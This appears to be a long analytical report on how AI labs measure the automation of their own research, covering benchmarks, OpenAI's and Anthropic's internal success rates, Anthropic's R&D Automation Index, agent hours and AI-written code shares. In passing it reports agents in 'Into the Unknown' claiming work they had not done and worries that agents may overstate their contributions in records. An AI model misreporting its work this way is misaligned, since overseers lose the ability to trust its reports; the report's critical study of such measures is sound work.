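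In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using literature up to 2025, and the team checked how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that researchers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as researchers but missed the specific approaches researchers pursued. The test measures conformity as much as taste, since a brilliant idea that nobody tried in 2026 would count as a miss.

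Laboratories don't seem to have let agents decide their research priorities or budgets. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents at four leading laboratories in early 2026, which found no sign that any of them had done so.

### Requests from real projects

People usually delegate tasks much smaller than a research agenda. A researcher in the middle of a project asks an agent for one step, such as repairing a training script, and expects it to respect all the decisions already made. This also takes judgement, because the researcher rarely restates those decisions in the request.

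In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) turned 75 such requests into a benchmark. They recruited researchers who supplied sessions and files from their own projects. For each task, the team cut a session off at a real request and restored the files to their state at that point, including old drafts and failed attempts. The agent gets the request and a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, about ten on average.

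Each task has a hidden checklist, averaging 15.6 yes-or-no items, that covers the request and requirements a competent researcher could infer from the project. Any valid method can pass. A judge model, GLM-5.3, marks each item, and a task counts as complete only if every item passes. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| Model | Tasks with every item passed | Average share of items passed |
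|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 86.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.8% | 79.7% |

Most failures were narrow. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 76 runs but missed only one or two items in 47 of them. Narrow failures can still be serious. In one task, two agents had to repair a program that trained a model to match images with three-dimensional scans. Both got the training running again, but one changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so the program no longer followed the method in the project's reference paper. A researcher who checked only that the training ran would have accepted both repairs.

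Lin and colleagues tested how much these inherited requirements matter by marking the same work against shorter checklists. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each completed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the stated deliverables and general professional standards. Their scores fell to between 28% and 40% when it also covered earlier decisions and the contents of the project files. Some of the drop occurs because a longer checklist is harder to pass in full. But DeepSeek and Kimi scored about the same on the short checklist and more than 11 points apart on the full one, so the extra items do distinguish between the models' abilities.

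The agents did best at preparing data and software, where the seven models passed all the relevant items 86% of the time on average. They did worst at designing experiments (59%) and running them (57%). Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell at once whether software installs, but has to judge for itself whether an experiment would answer the question.

The completion rates are less certain than the ranking. Two other models marked a sample of the work and agreed on 93% of items, but the same model was stricter in nine out of ten disagreements. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a slightly stricter judge could lower every completion rate considerably. The development process may also have made the tasks harder, because the team rechecked whether the list was strict enough whenever an agent passed every item. No human researchers attempted the tasks for comparison, so 66.2% does not mean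 two thirds of human performance.

### Directing other agents

An agent that hands work to another agent has to give clear instructions, because the second agent must infer whatever they leave out. It also has to split the problem, check the returned work and stop work that is leading nowhere. A good test would keep the workers the same and change only the directing agent. It would also compare the team with a single agent on the same total budget, because a team that uses three times as much might do better for that reason alone. To test checking, the designers could put a false result in the returned work and see whether the directing agent notices.

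TasteVal comes closest to testing how well a model directs other agents, because every Researcher has to direct the same Coder and can cancel an experiment while it is running. It covers writing instructions, interpreting results and stopping unpromising experiments. But the single Coder runs one experiment at a time, so the Researcher never has to divide work among several agents. Two monitoring models also review the messages in each direction, doing some of the checking that the Researcher would otherwise have to do.

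Jaffe and Sherburn compared this arrangement with a single agent that did everything itself. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder, which was also Opus 4.8, and 0.80 when it worked alone with the same processor time. The ratio of the two is 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 1.67, so the study can't rule out a moderate gain or loss from dividing the roles. The lone agent spent about half as much on model calls, $101 per run compared with $190.

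Kanke's study also included teams in which two copies of a model drafted experiments independently, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. These teams produced 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments per set of five than a single copy, but the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 1.52. Teams also cost 56% more, and produced 11 such experiments per $100, compared with 13 for single agents. Kanke fixed the division of labour in advance, so the result is more informative about that procedure than about any model's skill in organising a team.

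Evidence from tasks other than research is mixed. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agents did as well or better. They argue that a team loses information whenever one agent summarises its work for another, which a single agent does not have to do.

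*SwarmBench* (2026) reports a contrary result. A team led by Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a single Haiku 4.5 agent on three of four tasks, even though the single agent could keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the team. One proposed reason is that the lead agent could use helpers with complementary abilities. If some helpers were stronger models, the team may have won because of their abilities rather than because Haiku directed them well.

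*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) shows how hard it is to make such a comparison fair. On data-analysis tasks, GPT-5.5 did much better when it worked through other agents. To test whether the extra model calls were responsible, the experimenters made a lone GPT-5.5 agent use as many calls as the team. It typically ran one action and then repeated an answer until it had used up its calls. The number of calls evidently didn't explain the team's advantage, but working through other agents may have helped simply by making GPT-5.5 look at the data properly, which better instructions to the lone agent might also have achieved.

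This is very thin evidence that AI systems can manage research. Only the comparisons by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Kanke involve research tasks. Neither lets a model decide how to divide a project among several agents or shows a clear benefit from using more than one. The main agents in the shadow evaluations caught some false reports from their sub-agents, but nobody knows how many they missed.

Counts of sub-agents can't fill the gap, because they measure how much an agent delegates, not how well. An agent that splits a job badly may need more sub-agents than one that splits it well, and an agent that writes vague instructions may have to start new ones to redo the work. If one agent finishes a project with 5 sub-agents and another needs 20 to get the same result, a laboratory's usage figures will make the second look four times as good.

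## How often delegated research tasks succeed inside laboratories

When a researcher gives a task to an agent, the software logs the request, the agent's actions and anything the researcher types afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI judges to calculate success rates from these logs. One advantage of this evidence over benchmarks is that researchers set the tasks because they needed the results. But nobody defined success beforehand, so the judge has to infer what would have counted.

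### From a session log to a success rate

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why an evaluation gives different results on two computer clusters. After forty minutes, the agent reports that the clusters use different versions of a library. The researcher replies, "Check the random seeds too." The agent finds a second cause, and the log ends there. To count this session, a judge has to estimate how long the task would have taken a person and decide whether it succeeded and whether the researcher's reply was an intervention.

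The method OpenAI described in September 2026 uses an "agentic classifier", presumably a judge model that can look things up as well as read the log. It groups tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and keeps only those for which it can find a "ground truth outcome". OpenAI's chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Errors in the time estimates can distort the results because agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 one-hour tasks, of which 60% succeed, and 200 six-hour tasks, of which 20% succeed. If the judge misclassifies a tenth of the short tasks as long, the long group will contain 300 tasks and 100 successes, and its success rate will appear to be 33% instead of 20%. The judge may also overestimate a task's length because the agent struggled for hours, which moves failures into the long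 group and lowers its success rate. The estimates also depend on who is assumed to do the task, since the person who wrote a program may need twenty minutes for a repair that would take a newcomer half a day.

To decide whether the task succeeded, the judge needs evidence from after the agent stopped. If the agent changed code, that evidence might be that a colleague accepted the change. If the agent explained a strange result, the only evidence may be that the researcher said thanks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the researcher finds such a mistake two weeks later, the original log still looks like a success.

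A little algebra shows when this matters. Let $r$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported rate is then

$$b + (a-b)\,r$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.15$, a true rate of 35% appears as 41%. But a true rise of ten points appears as only 7.5 points, so a judge whose error rates stay the same will understate an improvement. The trend becomes misleading if those error rates change, for example because newer agents write more convincing accounts of failed work. This is a realistic worry because many agents in *Into the Unknown* claimed work they hadn't done.

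The number of interventions depends on the researcher as well as the agent. A researcher watching a single agent may step in after a minute to correct a mistake the agent might have fixed on its own, while one running sixteen agents may not look at any of them until they finish. Interventions could therefore become rarer as researchers run more agents at once, even if the agents don't get any better.

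Dropping unclear cases can also change the rate considerably. If 100 tasks include 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 unclear outcomes, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. The unclear cases probably differ from the clear ones. A researcher who gets a useless answer may close the session and do the job alone, leaving no record of the failure. Exploratory work probably produces clear outcomes less often than coding does. If so, dropping unclear cases skews the figures towards the kind of work that benchmarks already cover.

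### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI reported in September that success rates generally increased from January to July across several task lengths, but that agents still needed significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the rate of unaided success must have been less than half the overall success rate. If 60% of these tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% succeeded without help.

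The second report, from November, gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates them as follows:

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This is a big improvement in seven months, though agents completed fewer than half of the tasks in each group without help. They presumably completed some of the others with a person's help.

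The September and November figures are separate series. Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology, and the two reports also seem to count different things. In the example of the two clusters, the agent found the second cause only after a hint. That could count as a success with one intervention in the September report, but it shouldn't count towards the November rate because the agent didn't do it on its own. Subtracting a July figure in one report from an October figure in the other would therefore be a mistake. Both series cover March to July, so applying both methods to those months would show how much the method affects the figures.

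Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table below combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. According to TechRadar, the figures for communication and analysis are from August to October.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
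| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The last row refers to the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. It must work with a lot of other software and stay fast under heavy load, which may explain the low rate. More surprisingly, agents do much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one. This may be partly because a run that doesn't start is an obvious failure, whereas an agent that misses an early sign of trouble may leave a log that looks normal. The tasks may also differ in length, which affects success.

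These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of delegated tasks while inference code fell from 70% to 40%. If success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, the overall rate would still rise from 41% to 57%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

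There is some evidence that the delegated tasks changed. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use from January to August shows notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, which could have raised the overall rate. But researchers also delegated higher-level and longer tasks, which would have lowered the rate within each group if the tasks became harder in ways that the time estimates missed. OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating each month's rate with the March mix of tasks, just as a price index follows a fixed basket of goods.

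### Several tasks in a row

A research project usually requires many successful steps. Suppose it consists of four two-hour tasks, each with a 46% chance of unaided success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that an agent completes all four without help is

$$0.46^4 \approx 0.045$$

or a little over 4%. On average, about two of the four tasks would need a person, and this average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent.

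OpenAI's figures suggest that success on one part of a task is not independent of success on the next. A six-hour task is roughly two three-hour tasks in a row. If each half independently had a 46% chance of success, agents would complete about 21% of six-hour tasks, since $0.46^2$ is about 0.21. In October they completed 35% of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. In March they completed 13%, compared with the 5% expected if the halves were independent. The October figures fit a 46% chance of completing the first half and a 76% chance of completing the second after succeeding at the first. If the first task in the four-task project had a 46% chance of success and each of the next three had a 76% chance, the chance of finishing the project unaided would be about 20%.

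It makes sense that successes cluster within projects. An agent that has completed one task on a project probably has a clear request, working software and a kind of problem that suits it, all of which will help with the next task. If the request is vague or the software is broken, the agent may fail at every task.

Long projects are also harder because later tasks depend on earlier ones. An agent may choose the wrong data in the first task without anyone noticing, then use it to do the next three tasks correctly. A judge that looked at each task separately could count four successes even though the project's result was worthless.

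The calculation also assumes that nobody helps the agent. In practice, a researcher who sees a task fail can fix it and let the agent continue. The 4% or 20% is better understood as the chance that the agent finishes the project without help. For many researchers, the time each correction takes may matter more than how often they have to make one.

### Anthropic's open-ended sessions

Anthropic's best-known success rate appears much higher. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in late 2025. Its chart divides work into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems.

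Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% are success rates for differently defined groups of tasks, so they don't show that Claude is twice as reliable as OpenAI's agents. Anthropic defines its top group by how unclear the answer is, not by length, so a problem in it could take a person ten minutes or several days. One problem in that group was the debugging flag that crashed the training jobs, which Claude found in about two hours and which Anthropic says would normally have taken a person two to three days. OpenAI's classifier would presumably count that as a long task, but would count a puzzling error that an engineer could explain in half an hour as a short one.

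The companies also seem to treat unclear outcomes differently. OpenAI leaves unclear tasks out, while Anthropic requires that the agent "clearly succeeded", so an unclear session presumably doesn't count as a success. In the earlier example with 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 unclear outcomes, OpenAI's method gives 50% and Anthropic's stricter rule gives 30%. The figures differ in other ways too. Anthropic counts whole sessions, which may contain one task or several, its staff use different models and tools, and its figure dates from May, five months before the end of OpenAI's second series. Naam largely leaves Anthropic out of his comparison because the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

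A judge could become somewhat more lenient towards newer models, but probably not by enough to explain the rise in Anthropic's reported success rate from 26% to 76%. Suppose the judge always recognises 90% of real successes and at first wrongly passes 10% of failures. A reported rate of 26% then corresponds to a true rate of 20%. If Claude had not improved, the judge would have had to pass about 73% of failures for the reported rate to reach 76%.

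A change in the work staff gave Claude is a more plausible partial explanation. As they learned that Claude could investigate vague problems, they may have started to bring it many easy ones that they would previously have solved themselves. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the success rates it reports. It also reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, including on the most open-ended work. This decline is consistent with a real improvement, but it isn't independent evidence of one, because a session that needs a correction can't count as a success.

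### Which tasks can a researcher hand over and forget?

Letting an agent work unsupervised requires a success rate higher than 46%, so Naam estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

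These times are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Naam argues that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated task lengths in real work more than 100-fold. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% length increased much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

The two rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. Take 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, and apply METR's formula relating success to task length:

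| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% length grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% length hardly changed, because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Agents had become much better at tasks they used to fail, but apparently not much more reliable on short ones.

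The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far outside the range of the two groups. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% length would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% length would barely change. Naam's estimate should be more stable than this one because he works from OpenAI's monthly charts. He says that uncertainty about his adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

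Success in real work is also limited by factors other than the agent's ability. If one request in ten is impossible as written, no agent can succeed more than 90% of the time, and an agent must complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. A small error in estimating how many requests are impossible would then change the 80% length considerably. A researcher who interrupts an agent also rules out unaided success, even if the agent would have finished alone, whereas nobody interrupts agents during METR's tests.

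Naam's figures are good evidence that a model with a time horizon of many hours on METR's tasks can't be trusted with hours of unsupervised work in a real laboratory. His claim about growth is less convincing because it depends so much on choosing 80% as the success threshold. A researcher who checks every result would care more about the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time, which seems to be growing quickly.

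### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's September report said that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of having an automated research intern. By OpenAI's definition, such a system "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, and some of those tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for "a few days". According to The Information, the goal dates from October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman said he believed the company would have such a system by the following September.

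The least precise part of the definition is "can carry out". It could mean that the system has done such tasks at least once, that it usually succeeds at them, or that a researcher can rely on it to do them. OpenAI's figures easily meet the first standard but not the third. Whether they meet the second depends on how much help the system is allowed.

The goal is easier to meet because it covers only "well-defined" tasks. Someone has to specify the task, so the system needn't choose problems or decide what would count as an answer. Agents have beaten expert baselines on several benchmarks with fixed metrics, which supports this part of the claim. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations don't count against it, because those agents had to work out for themselves what evidence would answer the question. OpenAI's success rates don't quite fit the phrase "well-defined" because they cover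 whatever researchers asked for, including vague requests. They may therefore understate how well agents do when the task is clear.

In its September report, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the tasks in its data include a lot of technical support and routine monitoring. Human interns do such work too, but a laboratory usually hires an intern to carry out a project, and very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning.

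The claim covers work done "under human direction," so the intervention rate doesn't contradict it. Gear Live (2026) remarks that the comparison is fair because interns also need managing, but that this also limits what the milestone proves. The milestone proves less if people supplied the central diagnosis than if they gave small hints, and a count of interventions doesn't show which they did.

The evidence is weakest for tasks that would take "a few days". The main success rates in OpenAI's two reports cover tasks of up to one working day (eight hours). If the October trend held for longer tasks, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks (24 working hours) without help, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. With a person's help, the rate would be higher. TechRadar reports that coding agents have cut some work on testing experimental tools from several days to one. GPT-6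 Astra's reported time horizon of about a working week also suggests that OpenAI's best systems can complete some multi-day tasks when a program can check the result. OpenAI therefore probably has a system that can sometimes do such tasks, but little published evidence shows how often.

*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) already described the goal in March as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI did not add the reference to several days after the fact. The article called the system an "autonomous" research intern, while the September definition has it working under human direction. This isn't necessarily a retreat, because an intern who works under direction may still have a good deal of autonomy. But anyone who had expected agents to complete tasks on their own, as in the November figures, would have set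 a harder test.

OpenAI also cites evidence that doesn't come from its classifier. Several of its teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. OpenAI says that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where posts have increased to match. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI judge's ratings. Researchers could have asked a colleague but evidently found the agent's help good enough. However, the evidence most clearly shows that agents are good at answering technical questions, which is only a small part of an intern's job.

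In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He presumably knows both well, but he also has an interest in his employer's success. His preference could be sensible even if the model fails more often than an intern would, because an agent that fails in twenty minutes wastes much less of the researcher's time than an intern who fails in two weeks. But his task-by-task comparison doesn't account for the fact that an intern may take a single project through a whole summer and learn from its setbacks.

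The main objection is that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and then decided that it had met it. The September definition contains no minimum success rate, no limit on interventions and no list of tasks, so OpenAI could have made the same announcement if the success rate on multi-day tasks had been half as high. The company had also set itself a public deadline, which gave it a reason to want a positive answer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about faster AI progress at the same time and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. Evidence that AI was already doing an intern's work made that warning more urgent, which gave OpenAI another reason to say that it had met the goal.

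But OpenAI itself published the figures that critics use against it, including the intervention rates and monthly charts that Naam needed to make his argument, and he credits the company with setting the standard for openness. The announcement seems accurate if it means that OpenAI's agents can, with supervision, do some of the well-defined work an intern might do, but it would be misleading to take it to mean that a researcher can assign a three-day task and expect to find it finished.

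OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company could make success much easier to verify by deciding now which tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much help people may give. Outside researchers could then choose tasks that fit those rules and grade the results.

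## How much research work AI systems lead

Success rates cover only the tasks that researchers choose to hand over. An agent that succeeds at half of those tasks could be doing most of a laboratory's research or very little of it, depending on how much people delegate. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore also published measures of how much work agents do, such as hours of agent work, and of their share of the research, such as the fraction that Claude leads. However, these measures include failed work along with successful work.

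### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company built it. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

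Epoch AI had suggested that laboratories could classify their internal usage logs by type of task. Anthropic's list, unlike Epoch AI's, reflects what its staff did, at least in one month.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude does large chunks under close direction. None was at AL5. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the 26% it leads.

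Claude "leads" 26% of the work in the sense that it carries out that share with limited help. At AL4, a person has still decided what needs doing, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work Claude directs.

A breakdown by kind of task would show more about who directs the research than the total does. People still make the choices that shape the research if Claude leads mostly repairs and routine monitoring, but they may be giving up some of those choices if it also leads tasks such as deciding which experiments to scale up. AL5, the top of the scale, doesn't help much in measuring this, because Anthropic's version requires the AI to do everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution. An agent that chose its own research problems but needed a person's approval to deploy anything would still be at AL4, so the amount of work at AL5 could stay at zero long after agents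 had started setting the research agenda.

#### What the 26% is a share of

The share also depends on how much weight each category gets. Suppose that in one week a laboratory does 60 repairs of ten minutes each, 30 data-preparation jobs of an hour each, and 10 experiment designs of six hours each. If Claude leads only the repairs, its share is a third by category, 60% by task and 10% by hours.

None of these weights reflects how important a task is. Epoch AI warns that the fraction of tasks AI has automated would be hard to extrapolate, because forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must take over to set off an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could reach 90% on such an index while the remaining 10% of the work still determined how fast its research progressed.

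Written records will also cover some work better than others. Researchers may discuss a difficult crash in Slack for two days but choose their next project on a walk. If an agent has handled a chore for months, people may have stopped mentioning it. Chan and colleagues see a similar problem with staff surveys, since researchers may not report gains on tasks they no longer think of as part of their job. The index would be too low if the records leave out chores that agents handle, and probably too high if they leave out decisions that researchers make.

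#### How much rating errors could matter

AL3 contains so much of the work that small mistakes at its upper edge have a large effect. If the judge rated a tenth of the AL3 work one level too high, it would add 6.4 points to the AL4 share. The published 26% may already include such an error. If $x$ is the true AL4 share and 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, then

$$x + 0.1\,(90 - x) = 26$$

and $x$ is about 19%. Mistakes in both directions wouldn't cancel out, because there is more AL3 work to misplace. If the judge put a tenth of each level's work in the other, the true AL4 share would be about 21%.

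A constant rate of this error can't explain the rise since February. If the judge had rated a tenth of AL3 work too high then, the February figure would have been above 1% unless AL3 work made up less than a tenth of the total, which seems unlikely. The judge could have made more mistakes in August, when many more tasks were presumably close to the boundary. But for errors alone to raise the figure from 1% to 26%, it would have had to rate more than a quarter of AL3 work too high.

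The speed of the rise is harder to interpret than its direction, because a task counts toward the AL4 share only once it reaches AL4. If the degree of automation varies between tasks along a bell curve, and AL4 begins at a fixed point on it, the whole curve has to shift by about 1.7 standard deviations to move the share from 1% to 26%. A second shift of the same size would take the share to about 85%, and a third to over 99%. Steady progress would therefore look like a sharp rise followed by a plateau. This is a reason not to describe the change since February as a 26-fold increase in automation. It isn't a forecast, because the remaining tasks may well be harder to automate.

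#### Claude as the judge of Claude

The judge is a separate model, so it has no earlier conclusions of its own to defend. But it relies on what another Claude found in the records, and agents may have written some of those records. In *Into the Unknown*, about half of the agents' papers reported work that the agent had not done. If an agent's summary exaggerated its part in a repair, the judge could easily rate the task too high.

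Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties of measuring how much research AI leads. The company also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports.

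Those evaluators could check the index with fairly little work. If they re-rated a random sample of 200 tasks that the judge had put at AL4 and moved 20% of them down, the margin of error on that share would be between five and six points either way. They would also need a sample of AL3 tasks to catch any that the judge had rated too low. Human ratings have biases too, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers may want to protect their reputations by playing down AI's contribution.

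Some outside evidence comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements for their own work. This finding is compatible with the index, since an agent at AL4 still has a supervisor, but it doesn't fit well with headlines about Claude driving a quarter of the research.

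Anthropic said in September that it would publish these measurements regularly. ETV Bharat reports that on 5 November McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks", but Anthropic doesn't appear to have released a newer value of the index than August's.

### Agent hours and spending

Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and a later OpenAI figure is 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, summed across agents that may run at the same time. That is about as much as one agent per researcher running day and night.

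Running time is an unreliable measure of how much work a model does. A model that fixes a bug in one hour adds a third as much to the total as one that takes three hours to fix the same bug, so a faster model could lower the total while getting just as much done. The total also depends on whether it includes agents' idle time.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on a study of Anthropic's own workforce, published on 16 October, which found that agents there first worked more hours than people in March 2026. By August, the interactive agents alone, which employees direct themselves, were working six times as many hours as those employees. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) explains that these hours consist of computation and tool use and don't measure how much of the work was useful.

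Agents also spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If this applies to the same sessions, and the sixfold figure excludes waiting time, then for each hour an employee worked, agent sessions were open for about 30 hours and agents worked for six of them. The sixfold figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 because the study covers the whole company, including lawyers and salespeople.

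Agents pause for instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals, which suggests that people are in charge, but people evidently can't respond fast enough. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

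OpenAI also reports how much its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices outside customers pay. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median was over $600 a day, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. These amounts are based on OpenAI's price list rather than its actual costs, so a price change would alter them even if researchers worked the same way. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a skilled person, $600 would buy four hours of human work.

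The gap between the median and the 90th percentile suggests that averages such as 3.1 agent-workdays describe few people well. For example, if nine researchers each used one agent-workday and the tenth used 22, the average would be 3.1, more than three times what most of them used. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly and hesitantly.

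OpenAI's figures on concurrency, the number of agents someone runs at once, have a similar weakness because they are based on each day's peak. A researcher who briefly ran sixteen agents counts the same as one who ran sixteen all day.

The number of experiments per active experimenter is a more direct measure of research than running time. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly. With more computing power, researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

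### Why planning takes so few tokens

OpenAI has also sorted the output of its coding agents into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from "decide" to "communicate". It measures the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated the output. By August, agents were producing more in every category, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the total.

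Agents may do much of the planning even if it makes up a small share of their output, because plans can be short. Suppose an agent chose a research question in a plan of 1,000 tokens and then wrote 199,000 tokens of code, logs and analysis to answer it. Planning would make up 0.5% of its output, even though the agent had made the most important decision. If a researcher had written the plan instead, the agent's planning share would be zero. A chart of token shares would therefore look almost the same whether a laboratory's agents chose all of its projects or none.

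The comparison also depends on whether the count includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An agent might consider a dozen options at length before recommending one in a sentence. Leaving out the reasoning would make planning look smaller, and would probably affect planning more than coding, where the answer itself is long.

Counting sessions avoids some of these problems, since a short planning session counts as much as a long coding session. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic classified each session by its main goal. About 56% of sessions were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. But planning here means working out how to change the code before changing it. Much of it would be "design" in Epoch AI's terms, and little would be "decide". A session can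 also mix several kinds of work, so a decision made during a coding session would not be counted.

OpenAI states separately that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The token shares are consistent with this statement but barely support it. A better test would be to sample decisions about what to do next and find out whether a person or an AI system proposed the chosen option.

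### Shares of code written by AI

The best-known figures are for the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The Decoder puts the figure at over 90%, but it also counts scripts. The difference shows how much the share depends on which code is counted. At Google, AI generated 50% of new code, according to a 2026 Alphabet report cited by Chan and colleagues. Much code is also written partly by humans and partly by AI, and Chan and colleagues say that companies may have to build systems to track which parts are which.

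AI can write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as productive. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still does so, while an agent adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts and tests that nobody would otherwise have written. AI's share is 90% and total output has grown tenfold, but the engineer may be getting only slightly more done. For this reason, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

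The share of code written by AI also does not show who made the decisions. An engineer may dictate a function almost line by line, or may ask an agent to make a whole system faster and let it decide how. The code counts as AI-written in both cases.

### Measures that could show who sets direction

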